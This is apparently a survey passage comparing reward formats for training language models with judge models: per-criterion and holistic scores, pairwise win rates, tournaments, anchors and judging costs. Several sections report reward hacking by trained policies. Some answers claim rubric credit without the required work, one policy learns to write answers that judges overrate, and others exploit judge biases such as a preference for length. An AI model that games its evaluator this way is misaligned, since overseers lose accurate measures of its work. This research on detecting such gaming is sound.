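The score is positive if the judge favors yes, and it can be very large when the judge's confidence is very high. Suppose one answer scores 5, 5 and −5 on three criteria, and another scores 20, −5 and −5. The first satisfies two criteria and the second only one, but the second has the higher sum, 10 against 5, because its one very confident verdict outweighs the first answer's two ordinary ones.

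Converting each score to a probability solves this problem but pushes most scores close to 0 or 1. Fan and colleagues propose a compromise called dual-center clipping. For each group of answers, a program pools all the scores, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and finds the median of each. It then moves any score outside the range between the medians to the nearer one. In the example, the medians are −5 and 5, so the 20 becomes a 5. The better answer's scores now sum to 5, and the other's to −5.

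They tested the three versions by training Mistral-7B on writing tasks with 31 or 32 criteria each, using Qwen3.6-27B as the judge and three runs per version. The untrained model scored 43.3 on WritingBench. Training on raw scores raised this to 45.8, on probabilities to 48.5, and on clipped scores to 52.2. The standard deviation across runs was about 0.4 points, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

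The judge, criteria and weights were the same in all three versions, yet the choice of numbers changed the result by 6.4 points. This difference is as large as the biggest gap between holistic and per-criterion scoring in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. A poor result for one per-criterion formula therefore doesn't show that per-criterion scoring is a bad idea. The training experiment had no holistic run, so it can't show whether clipping would close the gap with holistic scoring.

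### What separate verdicts offer in return

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues) argues that per-criterion rewards help a policy learn because they give partial credit. An answer that satisfies three of seven requirements gets a higher reward than one that satisfies two. This is a clear advantage over a single pass-or-fail verdict, as the many identical rewards in the merged ProRubric run show. The advantage is smaller over a holistic score from 1 to 10, which can also give partial credit.

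Partial credit also stops distinguishing between answers when they all satisfy every criterion. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), after 600 training steps, every answer got full marks in 41.2 percent of the eight-answer groups. Some answers got full marks by claiming to satisfy the rubric while leaving out the derivation or explanation it asked for.

Judging each criterion separately made unsupported credit easier to catch. The experimenters told the judge to quote the supporting text for each criterion, and removed the credit if the quotation was missing or contained only a heading. A holistic judge could also explain its score, but one overall number gives an auditor no specific claim to check.

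Developers can also use per-criterion scores to find out what a policy is learning. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, 90.2 percent of the rubric weight was on criteria that only require something to be present. Training raised the success rate on those criteria from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while results on criteria about what to avoid got worse. A holistic score might have risen too, without showing that the policy was adding claims and neglecting their accuracy.

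Checks on individual verdicts can also reveal a failing judge. *Checking the Checkers* reports that with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly grew from 39 to 65 percent during training. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

Developers can improve a rubric once they know which criteria fail to separate good answers. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that the best answers deserve the most attention, because in their mathematical model a reward that misorders the top answers does far more harm under strong training than one that misorders the worst. Their method takes the two highest-scoring answers, asks a language model what distinguishes them, and adds criteria for the difference. Refining the rubric with four varied pairs of strong answers raised a medical model's HealthBench score from 30.0 to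 35.1 percent, with criterion scores summed throughout.

The formula can also adapt to the policy. The method in Tyagi, Guo and colleagues' *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (2026) keeps the human weights for evaluation but gives more weight in training to criteria that the policy can currently learn from. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a model from educational testing. It treats each criterion as an exam question with a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, which measures how sharply the question separates good answers from bad ones. An answer of quality $z$ passes with probability

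$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\big(a(z-b)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains the whole pattern of passes and failures, given a prior assumption that most answers are near average. Two answers with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards.

With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, this method scored 1.7 points higher than the weighted sum on average over four datasets, with one training run per condition. The score was the percentage of criteria satisfied. In the medical experiments above, that kind of score rose while the answers got worse, so the result doesn't show whether users would prefer the new policy's answers.

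No formula can correct a faulty criterion. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), a language model examined cases in which a rubric appeared to favor the worse of two answers. It attributed 14 percent of them to faulty criteria, such as those that relied on an outdated fact or required one particular choice when several were defensible. It attributed another 6 percent to criteria that asked for studies or statistics the judge couldn't verify, so that invented evidence earned credit. The paper proposes naming the expected sources in the rubric or letting the judge look them up, and rewarding answers for admitting that evidence is missing.

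## Scores against comparisons in writing and chat training

On research tasks, tournaments trained better agents than plain GRPO with absolute scores. The main comparison included only one pairwise run, so it was unclear whether tournaments also beat win rates. Several teams have since compared reward formats on writing and chat, where answers are much shorter. Rewards based on comparisons usually beat absolute scores there too, by widely varying amounts, but tournaments do worse than win rates.

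### A table of win rates for each criterion

In *MatrixReward*, from October 2026, Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with 16 different rewards. Three of them had also worked on *Tournament-GRPO*. Training ran for 480 steps on 2,560 requests from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and the model wrote eight answers of up to 2,048 tokens to each request. DeepSeek-V4-Flash read four sample answers to each request and then wrote three to five weighted criteria for it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was the judge.

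The team's new reward, also called MatrixReward, combines pairwise comparison with per-criterion judging:

1. The judge compares every pair of answers on every criterion. It may declare a tie, which counts as half a win.
2. A program works out each answer's win rate on each criterion. Eight answers and four criteria give a table with eight rows and four columns.
3. The program rescales the columns and weights the criteria.
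4. It combines the best result in each column into an imaginary ideal answer, and the worst results into an imaginary worst answer. The reward depends on how far a real answer is from each.

If $D_i^+$ is the distance of answer $i$ from the ideal and $D_i^-$ its distance from the worst, the quality reward is

$$r_i = \frac{D_i^-}{D_i^+ + D_i^-}.$$

In one training example, a user asks for a love poem with an unusual message: the girl doesn't give the speaker butterflies, because butterflies leave and these feelings will stay. Four of the eight poems had these win rates and rewards:

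| Poem | Is an original poem | Makes the requested contrast | Poetic craft | Tone | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The distances partly prevent a strong criterion from making up for a weak one. Suppose two criteria have equal weight, and the best answers have win rates of 1 on both while the worst have 0. An answer with win rates of 0.7 and 0.7 gets a reward of 0.70, while one with 1.0 and 0.4 gets 0.64, although their averages are equal. Among poor answers, the uneven one gets the higher reward. Win rates of 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.30, while 0.6 and 0 give 0.36. The policy therefore learns to balance the criteria when its answers are good and to concentrate on one when they are poor.

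The weights come from two sources. One is the importance that DeepSeek assigned to each criterion. The other is a formula that favors criteria on which the answers differ widely and which don't repeat each other:

$$d_k = \sigma_k \sum_{l \neq k} (1 - \rho_{kl}).$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of column $k$ after rescaling to the range 0 to 1, and $\rho_{kl}$ is its correlation with column $l$. The formula gives extra weight to noise, a weakness the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose three criteria largely agree, with correlations of 0.8, and the judge scores a fourth at random. If all four columns have the same spread, the random criterion gets 42 percent of the weight and the others get 19 percent each. Mixing in the importance weights reduces this effect. In the poem example, the importance weights dominate, and the final weights differ from DeepSeek's by at most about one percentage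 point.

### How much comparison added

The table gives averages over four benchmarks, for Qwen3-8B and for a replication with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Training reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic scores, GRPO | 54.77 | 38.28 |
| Per-criterion scores, GDPO | 55.62 | 38.31 |
| Tournament-GRPO | 57.82 | 46.58 |
| ArenaRL, all pairs in both orders | 58.62 | 47.04 |
| Pairwise comparison, ranks only | 61.49 | 47.67 |
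| Pairwise win rate | 61.79 | 48.04 |
| MatrixReward | 63.02 | 49.84 |

Every comparison format shown here beat every absolute one with both policies. The five comparison formats also ranked in the same order both times, a 1 in 120 chance if the order were random. Scoring the criteria separately made almost no difference on its own, since GDPO beat holistic GRPO by less than a point.

MatrixReward changes several things at once, so the team also ran a version without comparisons. The judge scored each answer alone on each criterion, and those scores replaced the win rates in the table. The later steps were the same. This control averaged 57.86 with Qwen3-8B, 5.16 points less than the full method. Comparison therefore accounts for nearly two-thirds of MatrixReward's 8.25-point lead over holistic GRPO.

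The research experiments left open whether tournaments did well only because their rewards covered a wider range, and the control helps answer this. Its rewards also cover a wide range, because the ideal and worst answers come from the group itself, but it still fell well short. The test is imperfect because using scores can distort the balance between criteria. Every column in a table of win rates averages 0.5, but in a table of scores one criterion may run from 0.8 to 0.9 and another from 0.2 to 0.9. The narrower criterion then contributes only about a tenth as much to the distances, so some of the 5.16 points may come from this imbalance.

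Other variants suggest that the final formula matters about as much as the detail of the judging. When the program averaged the per-criterion win rates, using the same weights, the score fell from 63.02 to 59.83, below the 61.79 from ordinary win rates, where the judge makes one overall choice per pair. When the judge gave its verdicts on all criteria in a single call per pair, the score was 62.23, so little of the benefit comes from judging each criterion in isolation. Using only DeepSeek's importance weights gave 60.24, a drop of 2.78 points from 63.02. Only one run is reported per variant, so differences of two or three points could be chance. A drop of 2.78 points would be surprising if the weight changes are typically as small as those in the poem example.

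### Where the gains appear

Two of the four benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2, have a judge compare the policy's answer with a stored answer from another model. WildBench and WritingBench score each answer alone. Averaging each pair of benchmarks separately gives a different picture:

| Training reward | Qwen3-8B, head-to-head | Qwen3-8B, scored alone | Qwen2.5-7B, head-to-head | Qwen2.5-7B, scored alone |
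|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic scores, GRPO | 48.5 | 61.1 | 26.1 | 50.5 |
| Tournament-GRPO | 55.1 | 60.5 | 40.3 | 52.9 |
| Pairwise win rate | 61.8 | 61.8 | 44.1 | 52.0 |
| MatrixReward | 63.3 | 62.7 | 45.7 | 53.9 |

Policies trained on win rates beat those trained on holistic scores by 13 to 18 points on the benchmarks that also compare responses head to head, but by only 0.7 to 1.5 points on the others.

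The head-to-head tests may have detected small improvements that separate scores miss. Or the policies may have learned what wins comparisons judged by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which also graded the benchmarks. A different evaluation judge would help distinguish these explanations, as it did for the research agents, but the study doesn't include one.

A study from August 2026 makes the pessimistic reading less likely. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several rewards and had OpenAI models grade the open-ended benchmarks. Their training judges were Llama models that they had trained on about 40,000 human preferences. These are the results with 8-billion-parameter judges and a policy that reasons before answering:

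| Training reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 |
| Score from a reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 |
| Probability of beating one reference | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 |
| Wins against eight fixed anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 |

Here, training on win counts beat training on reward-model scores by 6.8 points on WildBench. WildBench scores each answer alone, and its grader had no part in the training, so the gain is not just an effect of testing by comparison.

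However, the baseline is weaker than the one in *MatrixReward*. The reward model outputs a number without written reasoning, and it learned only which answer people had preferred, while the comparing judge also learned from people's written explanations. The study has no judge that reasons about a single answer before scoring it, so the 6.8 points combine the effects of comparison, reasoning and richer training data.

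### Ranking without comparing

Comparison lets the judge see another answer and discards the size of the gap between answers. GOPO, the rank-based method introduced earlier, only discards the size of the gap, because it ranks answers that were scored separately.

The runs in *MatrixReward* include both kinds of reward with both kinds of judging. These are the four-benchmark averages for Qwen3-8B:

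| How the judge assesses answers | Reward uses scores or win rates | Reward uses only the order |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer alone | 54.77 (GRPO) | 53.53 (GOPO) |
| In pairs | 61.79 | 61.49 |

Moving from separate scores to pairs adds 7 to 8 points, while keeping only the order has little effect and slightly lowers the average. With Qwen2.5-7B, pairs add 10 to 13 points, and keeping only the order lowers the result by 3.4 points with separate scores and 0.4 with pairs. The benefit seems to come from showing the judge two answers together. The top row doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because GRPO used one holistic score and GOPO a combination of per-criterion scores, but a large benefit from ranking alone should still have been visible.

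Choi and colleagues got better results for GOPO in their own experiments. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on summaries and chat, with a reward model scoring each answer. GPT-5 then chose between answers from the GOPO and GRPO policies at the same training step. With the 8B policy, GOPO won 57 percent of comparisons on summaries and 53 percent on chat, averaged over eight checkpoints and three sampling temperatures. With the 4B policy, its final win rates on summaries were 49 to 54 percent.

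The type of score could explain why GOPO did well here but not in *MatrixReward*. A reward model's finely graded scores rarely tie, but a judge's scores tie more often, and GOPO must then break the ties arbitrarily or give tied scores the same rank.

GOPO's lead may not come from ranking at all. GOPO's fixed scale from +2 to −2 spreads the advantages more widely than GRPO does. By Choi and colleagues' own formula, the squared size of the random part of the gradient is larger by a factor of

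$$\frac{4(K+1)}{3(K-1)},$$

or 1.71 for groups of eight, which makes that part about 31 percent larger. They found that GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps and also drifted away from the starting model faster. Larger updates could produce both effects. A GRPO run with its advantages multiplied by 1.31 would show how much is left for ranking to explain.

### Why tournaments fell behind

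Win rates beat Tournament-GRPO by 3.97 points with Qwen3-8B and by 1.46 with Qwen2.5-7B. On research reports, the best tournaments had been ahead.

The number of repeats is an obvious suspect. *MatrixReward* describes it only as a setting that varies by run and doesn't give the value for these results. It matters a great deal, as a calculation with the 80-percent judge from earlier shows. Over many groups, the average correlation between an answer's reward and its true rank would be roughly:

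| Reward for eight answers | Judge decisions | Correlation with true rank |
|---|---|---|
| One knockout | 7 | 0.49 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 0.74 |
| Pairwise win rate | 28 | 0.79 |

If the tournament run used one or two knockouts, its rewards were much noisier than the win rates. Even with four, the tournament's correlation would be slightly lower. With a judge that never makes mistakes, the win rate's correlation would be 1.00, but a single knockout's would be only 0.77 because its results also depend on the random draw. On this measure, the chat result is expected but the research report result is surprising. Tournaments could still train a better policy if the extra weight on the best answer is useful, which the correlation doesn't capture.

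The treatment of ties gave win rates another advantage on chat. Shen and colleagues let the judge declare a tie in the pairwise runs, so two equally good answers could get equal rewards, whereas a knockout match must eliminate one of them. Yang and colleagues had required a winner in every match on research reports, in both formats, so their pairwise run had to treat many near-ties as real differences.

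Length is harder to connect to the result. A research rollout could reach 18,000 tokens, about nine times the limit for a chat answer, and judges probably make more mistakes on long reports. But averaging over seven opponents would help more with a less accurate judge, which favors win rates. Length could favor tournaments only indirectly, for example if a judge that struggles to compare two long reports is swayed by their display order. Repeated tournaments reshuffle that order, while Yang and colleagues' pairwise run showed each pair only once.

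The two studies also used different judges, Qwen2.5-72B for research and the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for chat, and both relied mainly on single runs. On research tasks, changing only the number of tournaments moved the score by up to ten points, so a reversal of about four points needs no special explanation.

Shen and colleagues replaced ArenaRL's seeded knockout with a comparison of every pair in both orders, so their run labeled ArenaRL doesn't test brackets. The main difference from the "ranks only" run was that the judge scored both answers instead of naming the better one. The ArenaRL run should have had less position bias, yet it averaged 2.87 points lower with Qwen3-8B and 0.63 lower with Qwen2.5-7B. Asking for two scores may be a worse way to compare answers, or the lower averages may be another sign of how much single runs vary.

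### One reference, several anchors or the whole group

Instead of comparing every pair, the judge can compare each answer with one or more anchors.

The simplest version has one reference and two possible rewards. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, included it among their baselines. An answer earned a reward only if a judge preferred it to an answer by GPT-4o. Two other baselines used a score from 1 to 10 for each answer, with and without a rubric. All of them trained on 7,500 chat requests with Qwen3-235B as the judge, and GPT-4o graded the final policies. The averages over the paper's chat and writing benchmarks were:

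| Training reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 24.30 | 53.95 |
| Score without a rubric | 35.79 | 62.99 |
| Comparison with GPT-4o's answer | 39.94 | 66.97 |
| Score with a rubric | 40.11 | 67.08 |

Comparison beat plain scores by about four points with both policies, but adding a rubric to the scores eliminated the gap. This is the best evidence in chat training that absolute scores can match comparison. It is consistent with *MatrixReward*, where holistic scores lost by seven points despite a rubric, because the comparison here was much cruder. It gave an answer that narrowly beat GPT-4o's the same reward as one that was far better, whereas a win rate against seven other answers makes finer distinctions.

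In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues get finer rewards by comparing each answer with eight anchors written by a copy of the policy from before training. The reward is the number of anchors the answer beats. In the results above, this did slightly better than counting wins within the group. But fixed anchors can become too easy as the policy improves. If answers beat each anchor 95 percent of the time, independently, about two-thirds of them beat all eight and tie at the maximum reward. Win rates within the group don't have this problem, because the opponents improve along with the policy.

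They also tried to make each verdict more reliable by having the judge vote eight times on each pair, with random sampling so that the votes could differ. For wins within the group, combining voting with a method that removes preference cycles raised the AlpacaEval score from 38.7 to 40.0. For anchors, voting alone raised it from 39.4 to 41.3. Without cycle removal, scores were 1.9 points lower with the 8B judge and 0.6 lower with the 3B judge. More votes and more anchors continued to help, with diminishing returns, although 256 anchors did no better than a smaller number and sometimes slightly worse.

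Both *RRC* and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of an open-weight chat model, warn against using as a reward the probability that a language model assigns to the letter A or B when it chooses between two answers. Once the judge has reasoned its way to a verdict, it is nearly certain, so a tiny difference in quality can earn almost the full reward. In the Beam runs, plain verdicts against an anchor worked better than these probabilities. They also worked better than separate scores, which spanned only about a quarter of the reward range within each group. The Beam team kept the display order the same for every answer to a given request, so that position bias mostly cancels within the group.

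Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, tested how many answers the judge should see at once. Their judge reasons about the answers and gives each a score from 0 to 10, even when it reads several together, and an answer's reward is its average score. They tried four versions:

- The judge scores each answer alone.
- It scores each answer next to a "pivot", one answer picked at random from the group.
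- It scores every pair.
- It scores answers in threes.

In the paired versions, the judge sees each pair in both orders. On the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2, the trained policy's win rate rose as the judge made more judgments. On creative writing and AlpacaEval 2, comparing answers in pairs gave most of the benefit, and comparing them in groups of three added little. Hard prompts may need more judgments because the differences between answers are harder to see.

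For mathematics and physics, the same team had the judge score each answer alone. Those answers are right or wrong, so the judge can assess one without seeing another. A judge can also check a date or a citation in a single research report, but it may need a second report to notice that the first leaves out much of the literature.

### Whether comparison stops a policy from gaming the judge

*UniCreative* (2026), which trains models for creative writing, also argues for comparison. It argues that a score such as 8 out of 10 means little without a fixed reference, and that choosing between two answers reduces the gaming common with numerical rewards, such as padding.

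Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, put comparison to a harder test. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the trusted grader and trained smaller Qwen3-8B judges to agree with it. Some judges named the better answer immediately, and others reasoned first. Their accuracy on pairs of fixed answers, in percent, was:

| Judge | Answers immediately | Reasons first |
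|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.8 | 85.0 |
| After training | 90.0 | 94.8 |

They then trained policies with the two trained judges, using pairwise win rates as the reward. The policy trained with the judge that answered immediately earned increasing reward from that judge while its ratings from the trusted grader fell, even though the judge was 90 percent accurate on fixed answers.

Training with the reasoning judge taught a Llama-3.1-8B policy to write answers that language-model judges overrate. The policy scored 90.8 on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2 and 86.2 on the hard prompts, close to the 92.4 and 86.8 of OpenAI's o3, a far stronger model. Both the trusted grader and GPT-4.1, which graded the benchmark but played no part in the training, overrated the policy's answers.

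Comparison therefore didn't prevent gaming. Liu and colleagues saw the same behavior with judges that scored each answer alone. The Llama policy trained that way reached 89.6 on creative writing but only 39.1 on hard prompts. The policy trained by comparison had a far more inflated score on hard prompts, but its judge was twice the size of the scoring judge, so the difference may not come from the format.

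This weakens the evidence from head-to-head benchmarks, including those on which *MatrixReward* found its largest gains. A high win rate can come from better answers or from answers that deceive the judge, and changing the evaluation judge doesn't always reveal which. Reading a sample of the answers shows the difference, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the problem.

The Beam team had similar trouble with a judge that compared answers. In its first attempt, the policy's ratings peaked early and then collapsed as the policy learned to exploit the judge. In the final version, ratings rose throughout training, but the team still had to subtract a length penalty because the judge preferred longer answers even when comparing them directly.

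## Judge calls, tokens and training time

Comparison formats trained better policies in most of these experiments, but they required more work from the judge. The formats rank differently depending on whether that work is measured in judge calls, tokens or hours of training.

### The cost of judging eight reports

For a group of eight reports and a rubric of five to seven criteria, the number of judge calls understates how many tokens it takes to compare reports, because each comparison prompt contains at least two of them.

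If a format makes $C$ calls that contain $N$ reports in total, each report has $L$ tokens, and the query, rubric and instructions take $p$ tokens, then the judge reads

$$T = Cp + NL$$

tokens per group. The table assumes reports of 3,000 tokens and 500 tokens for everything else. The last column gives the number of judge replies that have to come one after another.

| Format | Calls | Reports read | Tokens read | Rounds |
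|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 8 | 8 | 28,000 | 1 |
| Per-criterion | 40–56 | 40–56 | 140,000–196,000 | 1 |
| All pairs | 28 | 56 | 182,000 | 1 |
| 1 knockout | 7 | 14 | 45,500 | 3 |
| 3 knockouts | 21 | 42 | 136,500 | 3 |
| 1 tournament, matches of four | 3 | 12 | 37,500 | 2 |
| 8 tournaments, matches of four | 24 | 96 | 300,000 | 2 |

A single tournament with matches of four needs the fewest judge calls, but the judge reads 50 percent more reports than in holistic scoring. Running eight of these tournaments gave the best research score at step 1,100. That setting needs fewer calls than comparing all pairs, but the judge reads 71 percent more reports, and it uses the most tokens of any format in the table.

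Yang and colleagues show that the number of tournament calls grows in proportion to the number of rollouts in a group, while the number of pairs grows with the square of that number. Compared with judging every pair, three knockout tournaments take 25 percent fewer calls for a group of eight and 62 percent fewer for a group of 16 (45 calls instead of 120).

ArenaRL judges each of its 14 matches in both display orders, so its judge reads 56 rollouts, counting repeats, over 28 calls. Judging all pairs in one order takes the same number of calls and readings. The bracket therefore halves the judging only when compared with an all-pairs format that also uses both orders.

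### Caching and waiting

Many servers cache the start of a prompt. If two prompts begin with the same text, the server processes that text once and reuses the result. The order of a prompt's parts therefore affects how much text the server has to process.

Yang and colleagues' per-criterion prompt puts the report before the criterion, so the seven prompts for one report are identical almost to the end. With caching, the server would process each report once instead of seven times. If a criterion takes 100 tokens, the total falls from 196,000 tokens to about 33,000, close to the total for holistic scoring.

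Caching helps less with pairs. The server can reuse the first report in a prompt but has to process the second one again each time, because how a language model processes a text depends on everything before it. If the lower-numbered report always comes first, the server has to process a full report 35 times for 28 pairs, instead of 56 times. Prompts in knockouts with fresh random draws share even less text.

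The reward format also affects how long training waits for the judge. A judge can score a report as soon as the policy finishes it, while a comparison has to wait for the slower of two reports. Once all the reports are finished, the judge can compare all 28 pairs at once if it has enough processors, but the second round of a knockout can't start until the first has produced its winners. Repeated knockouts are independent, so four can run in parallel, as 16 calls, then eight, then four, without adding rounds. Three rounds add little time if the judge replies in a few tokens, but if it reasons at length before each verdict, the policy's processors may sit idle for much longer.

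### Measured tokens

*RankBuffer* reports calls and tokens for several formats under the same conditions, so the account can be checked against it. Its runs trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps on 1,000 chat requests, with eight answers per request. The table shows each format's usage as a multiple of that for holistic scoring with GRPO, which took 31,374 calls and 25 million tokens. The answers-read column is calculated from the number of calls and the number of answers in each call.

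| Format | Calls | Answers read | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-criterion scores, GDPO | 4.6 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 3 knockouts | 2.7 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| ArenaRL, both orders | 3.2 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| All pairs, ranks only | 3.3 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

The number of answers the judge reads predicts token use to within about a third, while the number of calls is off by a factor of two for every comparison format. Call counts also rank the formats in the wrong order, since per-criterion scoring made 40 percent more calls than all-pairs comparison but used less than half the tokens.

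Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in *MatrixReward*. Over the whole run, scoring each answer alone took 0.07 billion judge tokens. Comparing every pair took 0.52 billion when the judge assessed all the criteria in one call, and 2.00 billion when it assessed each criterion in a separate call. A call about one criterion used almost as many tokens (2,321) as a call about all of them (2,408), because the two answers take up most of the prompt. Separate calls therefore nearly quadrupled token use, but raised benchmark scores by less than a point. Caching would not have helped much, since the prompt for separate calls states the criterion before the answers.

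Per-criterion scoring doesn't need a separate call for each criterion either. SAW, one of Shen and colleagues' scoring methods, adjusts the weights of individual criteria but used only eight calls per group, so its judge must have graded all of an answer's criteria together. The 40 to 56 calls described above are needed only if the judge must grade each criterion without seeing the others.

In *MatrixReward*, a call for the ordinary win rate used 2.5 times as many tokens as a scoring call, and in *RankBuffer* an all-pairs call used 2.3 times as many. Both ratios are unexpectedly high, because a prompt with two answers needs only one copy of the query and rubric and so should be less than twice as long as a prompt with one answer. The most likely explanation is that policies trained by comparison wrote longer answers. If so, comparison increases the judge's token use both because the judge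 reads answers more times and because the answers are longer.

### Measured hours

Yang and colleagues report the training time for their research agents along with the number of judge calls per query:

| Training reward | Calls per query | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | 8 | 11.48 |
| 1 knockout | 7 | 59.65 |
| 2 knockouts | 14 | 62.91 |
| 3 knockouts | 21 | 67.77 |
| 4 knockouts | 28 | 73.05 |
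| All pairs | 28 | 88.59 |

The first row is misleading because it gives eight calls for all five runs with absolute scores, which is right only for the two holistic ones. The other three scored each criterion separately, which takes 40 to 56 calls, so the average over the five is between 27 and 37. If the hours are also an average over the five runs, absolute scoring made about as many calls as comparing all pairs and took an eighth of the time.

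A single knockout tournament makes one call fewer than holistic scoring, but the run that used it took five times as long as the scoring runs. Each further knockout added only three to five hours, or 4.5 on average. Extending that trend back to zero knockouts leaves about 55 hours that the number of calls doesn't explain, nearly five times the length of a scoring run.

Longer prompts can't explain this, because each added knockout uses the same long prompts as the first. Waiting between rounds might explain part of it, since repeated knockouts can run in the same three rounds. But comparing all pairs requires no rounds and took the longest.

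The paper doesn't explain the gap. The comparison-trained policies may have searched and written more, which would lengthen every step regardless of the judge. The software may have handled comparisons less efficiently, for instance by holding finished reports until the whole group was ready. Or the runs may have shared their machines with other work. Separate timings for the rollouts, judging and updates would show which explanation is right.

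The time saving that Yang and colleagues claim for tournaments is hard to attribute to fewer judge calls. Three knockouts made 25 percent fewer calls than all pairs and took 23.5 percent less time, a saving of 20.8 hours. Four knockouts used the same prompt as all pairs and made exactly as many calls, but still finished 15.5 hours sooner, which is about three-quarters of the saving from three knockouts.

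The total budget is also unclear. Yang and colleagues report 1,696 to 3,648 GPU-hours for a tournament run, depending on the setting, but the four-knockout run in the table comes to 584 GPU-hours on eight GPUs. Training beyond the first checkpoint would explain some of the difference, and extra GPUs for the judge might explain more.

In their study of reasoning judges, Liu and colleagues report that pairwise training took roughly six times as long as training with separate scores on the same hardware. This is plausible, since with eight answers per group, comparing every pair takes 3.5 times as many judge calls and gives the judge seven times as many answers to read.

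Their most thorough scoring judge produced 982 tokens of reasoning per verdict, against 43 for the briefest. Generating text is slower than reading it, so the number of calls matters more for such a judge than for one that replies with a single number. The team used 32 GPUs for the policy and another 32 to host the judge. Training for 1,200 steps with separate scores took about 120 hours, and six times that would be a month. They gave the compute required as their reason for not running larger pairwise experiments, which also limits the evidence about pairwise comparison.

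### Fewer comparisons per group

Comparing a group of reports takes the fewest calls and tokens when the judge sees them all at once. *RewardAnything* (2025) trains a judge to score and rank every candidate in a single call. For eight reports, the judge needs one call and reads each report once, as in holistic scoring. However, the prompt runs to about 24,000 tokens, and this format has proved sensitive to wording and position.

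The random pivot that Aggarwal and colleagues tested takes 14 judge calls for a group of eight, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. Switching from scores to all pairs improved results, and the pivot achieved 24 percent of that improvement on AlpacaEval 2 with a correction for length, 31 percent on hard prompts and 65 percent on creative writing. The gain on hard prompts was about as large as its margin of error.

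The judge also has to give scores when it compares answers with a pivot. If it only named a winner, the seven answers would be split into those that beat the pivot and those that lost to it, and a very good or very bad pivot would put nearly all of them in the same group.

*Tournament Style RL*, presented at ICML 2026, replaces the pivot with a small set of reference answers that span a range of quality. The developers collect and rank these references before training and never change them. A judge compares each new answer with every reference, and the answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The method clearly outperformed existing ones on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the outputs blind agreed. Such human judgments are rare in this literature, where another language model usually does the grading.

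Comparing each answer with fixed references takes fewer calls than comparing all pairs only if the group is large enough. With four references, a group of eight answers needs 32 calls, more than the 28 for all pairs, but a group of 16 needs 64 instead of 120. Fixed references also let the judge assess each answer before the rest of the group is ready.

Because the seven references are ranked, a judge could place an answer among them with only three comparisons, by starting in the middle and halving the range each time. But a mistake in the first comparison would put the answer in the wrong half of the scale. If the judge compares the answer with all seven references, one mistake changes the reward by only a seventh.

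### Reusing judged answers

*RankBuffer*, from September 2026, keeps ranked anchors for each query and updates them as the policy improves. Its main version starts with four answers from Nectar, a public dataset that ranks seven answers to each request. Every time the query comes up, the method does the following:

1. The judge reads all the anchors, ordered from worst to best, together with one new answer, and says where the answer belongs. The eight calls can run in parallel.
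2. If several new answers land between the same two anchors, the judge ranks them in one further call.
3. The program joins these rankings into one order and assigns evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1.
4. The best answer above the top anchor and the worst below the bottom one become new anchors. A crowded interval contributes its middle answer, and anchors that no longer separate anything drop out.

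This took about nine calls per group, nearly as few as holistic scoring. The policy averaged 57.3 on four chat and writing benchmarks, compared with 57.7 for win rates from all pairs, 56.8 for three knockouts and 53.4 for the best method with absolute scores. The same model judged both training and evaluation, and differences of half a point between single runs mean little, so the method did about as well as the other comparison formats.

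The paper's goal is comparison with nearly as few judge calls and tokens as separate scoring. The method met that goal for calls but not for tokens, because every placement prompt includes the anchors. The run used 89 million tokens, 3.5 times as many as holistic scoring but less than half as many as win rates from all pairs. Dropping the second step saved 16 percent of the calls and lowered the result by 2.9 points.

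Even the token saving compared with all pairs might not carry over to research reports. The buffer held about six anchors on average, so the eight placement calls contained roughly 55 answers, about as many as all pairs would. *RankBuffer* saved tokens only because its answers were, on average, less than half as long as those in the all-pairs run. If anchors and reports were 3,000 tokens each, placement would take about 172,000 tokens, against 182,000 for all pairs. With caching, the server would process the six anchors and eight reports only once each, because the anchors come first in the prompt and are the same for the whole group. That would take about 43,000 tokens, not counting any ranking within intervals.

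### Outdated anchors

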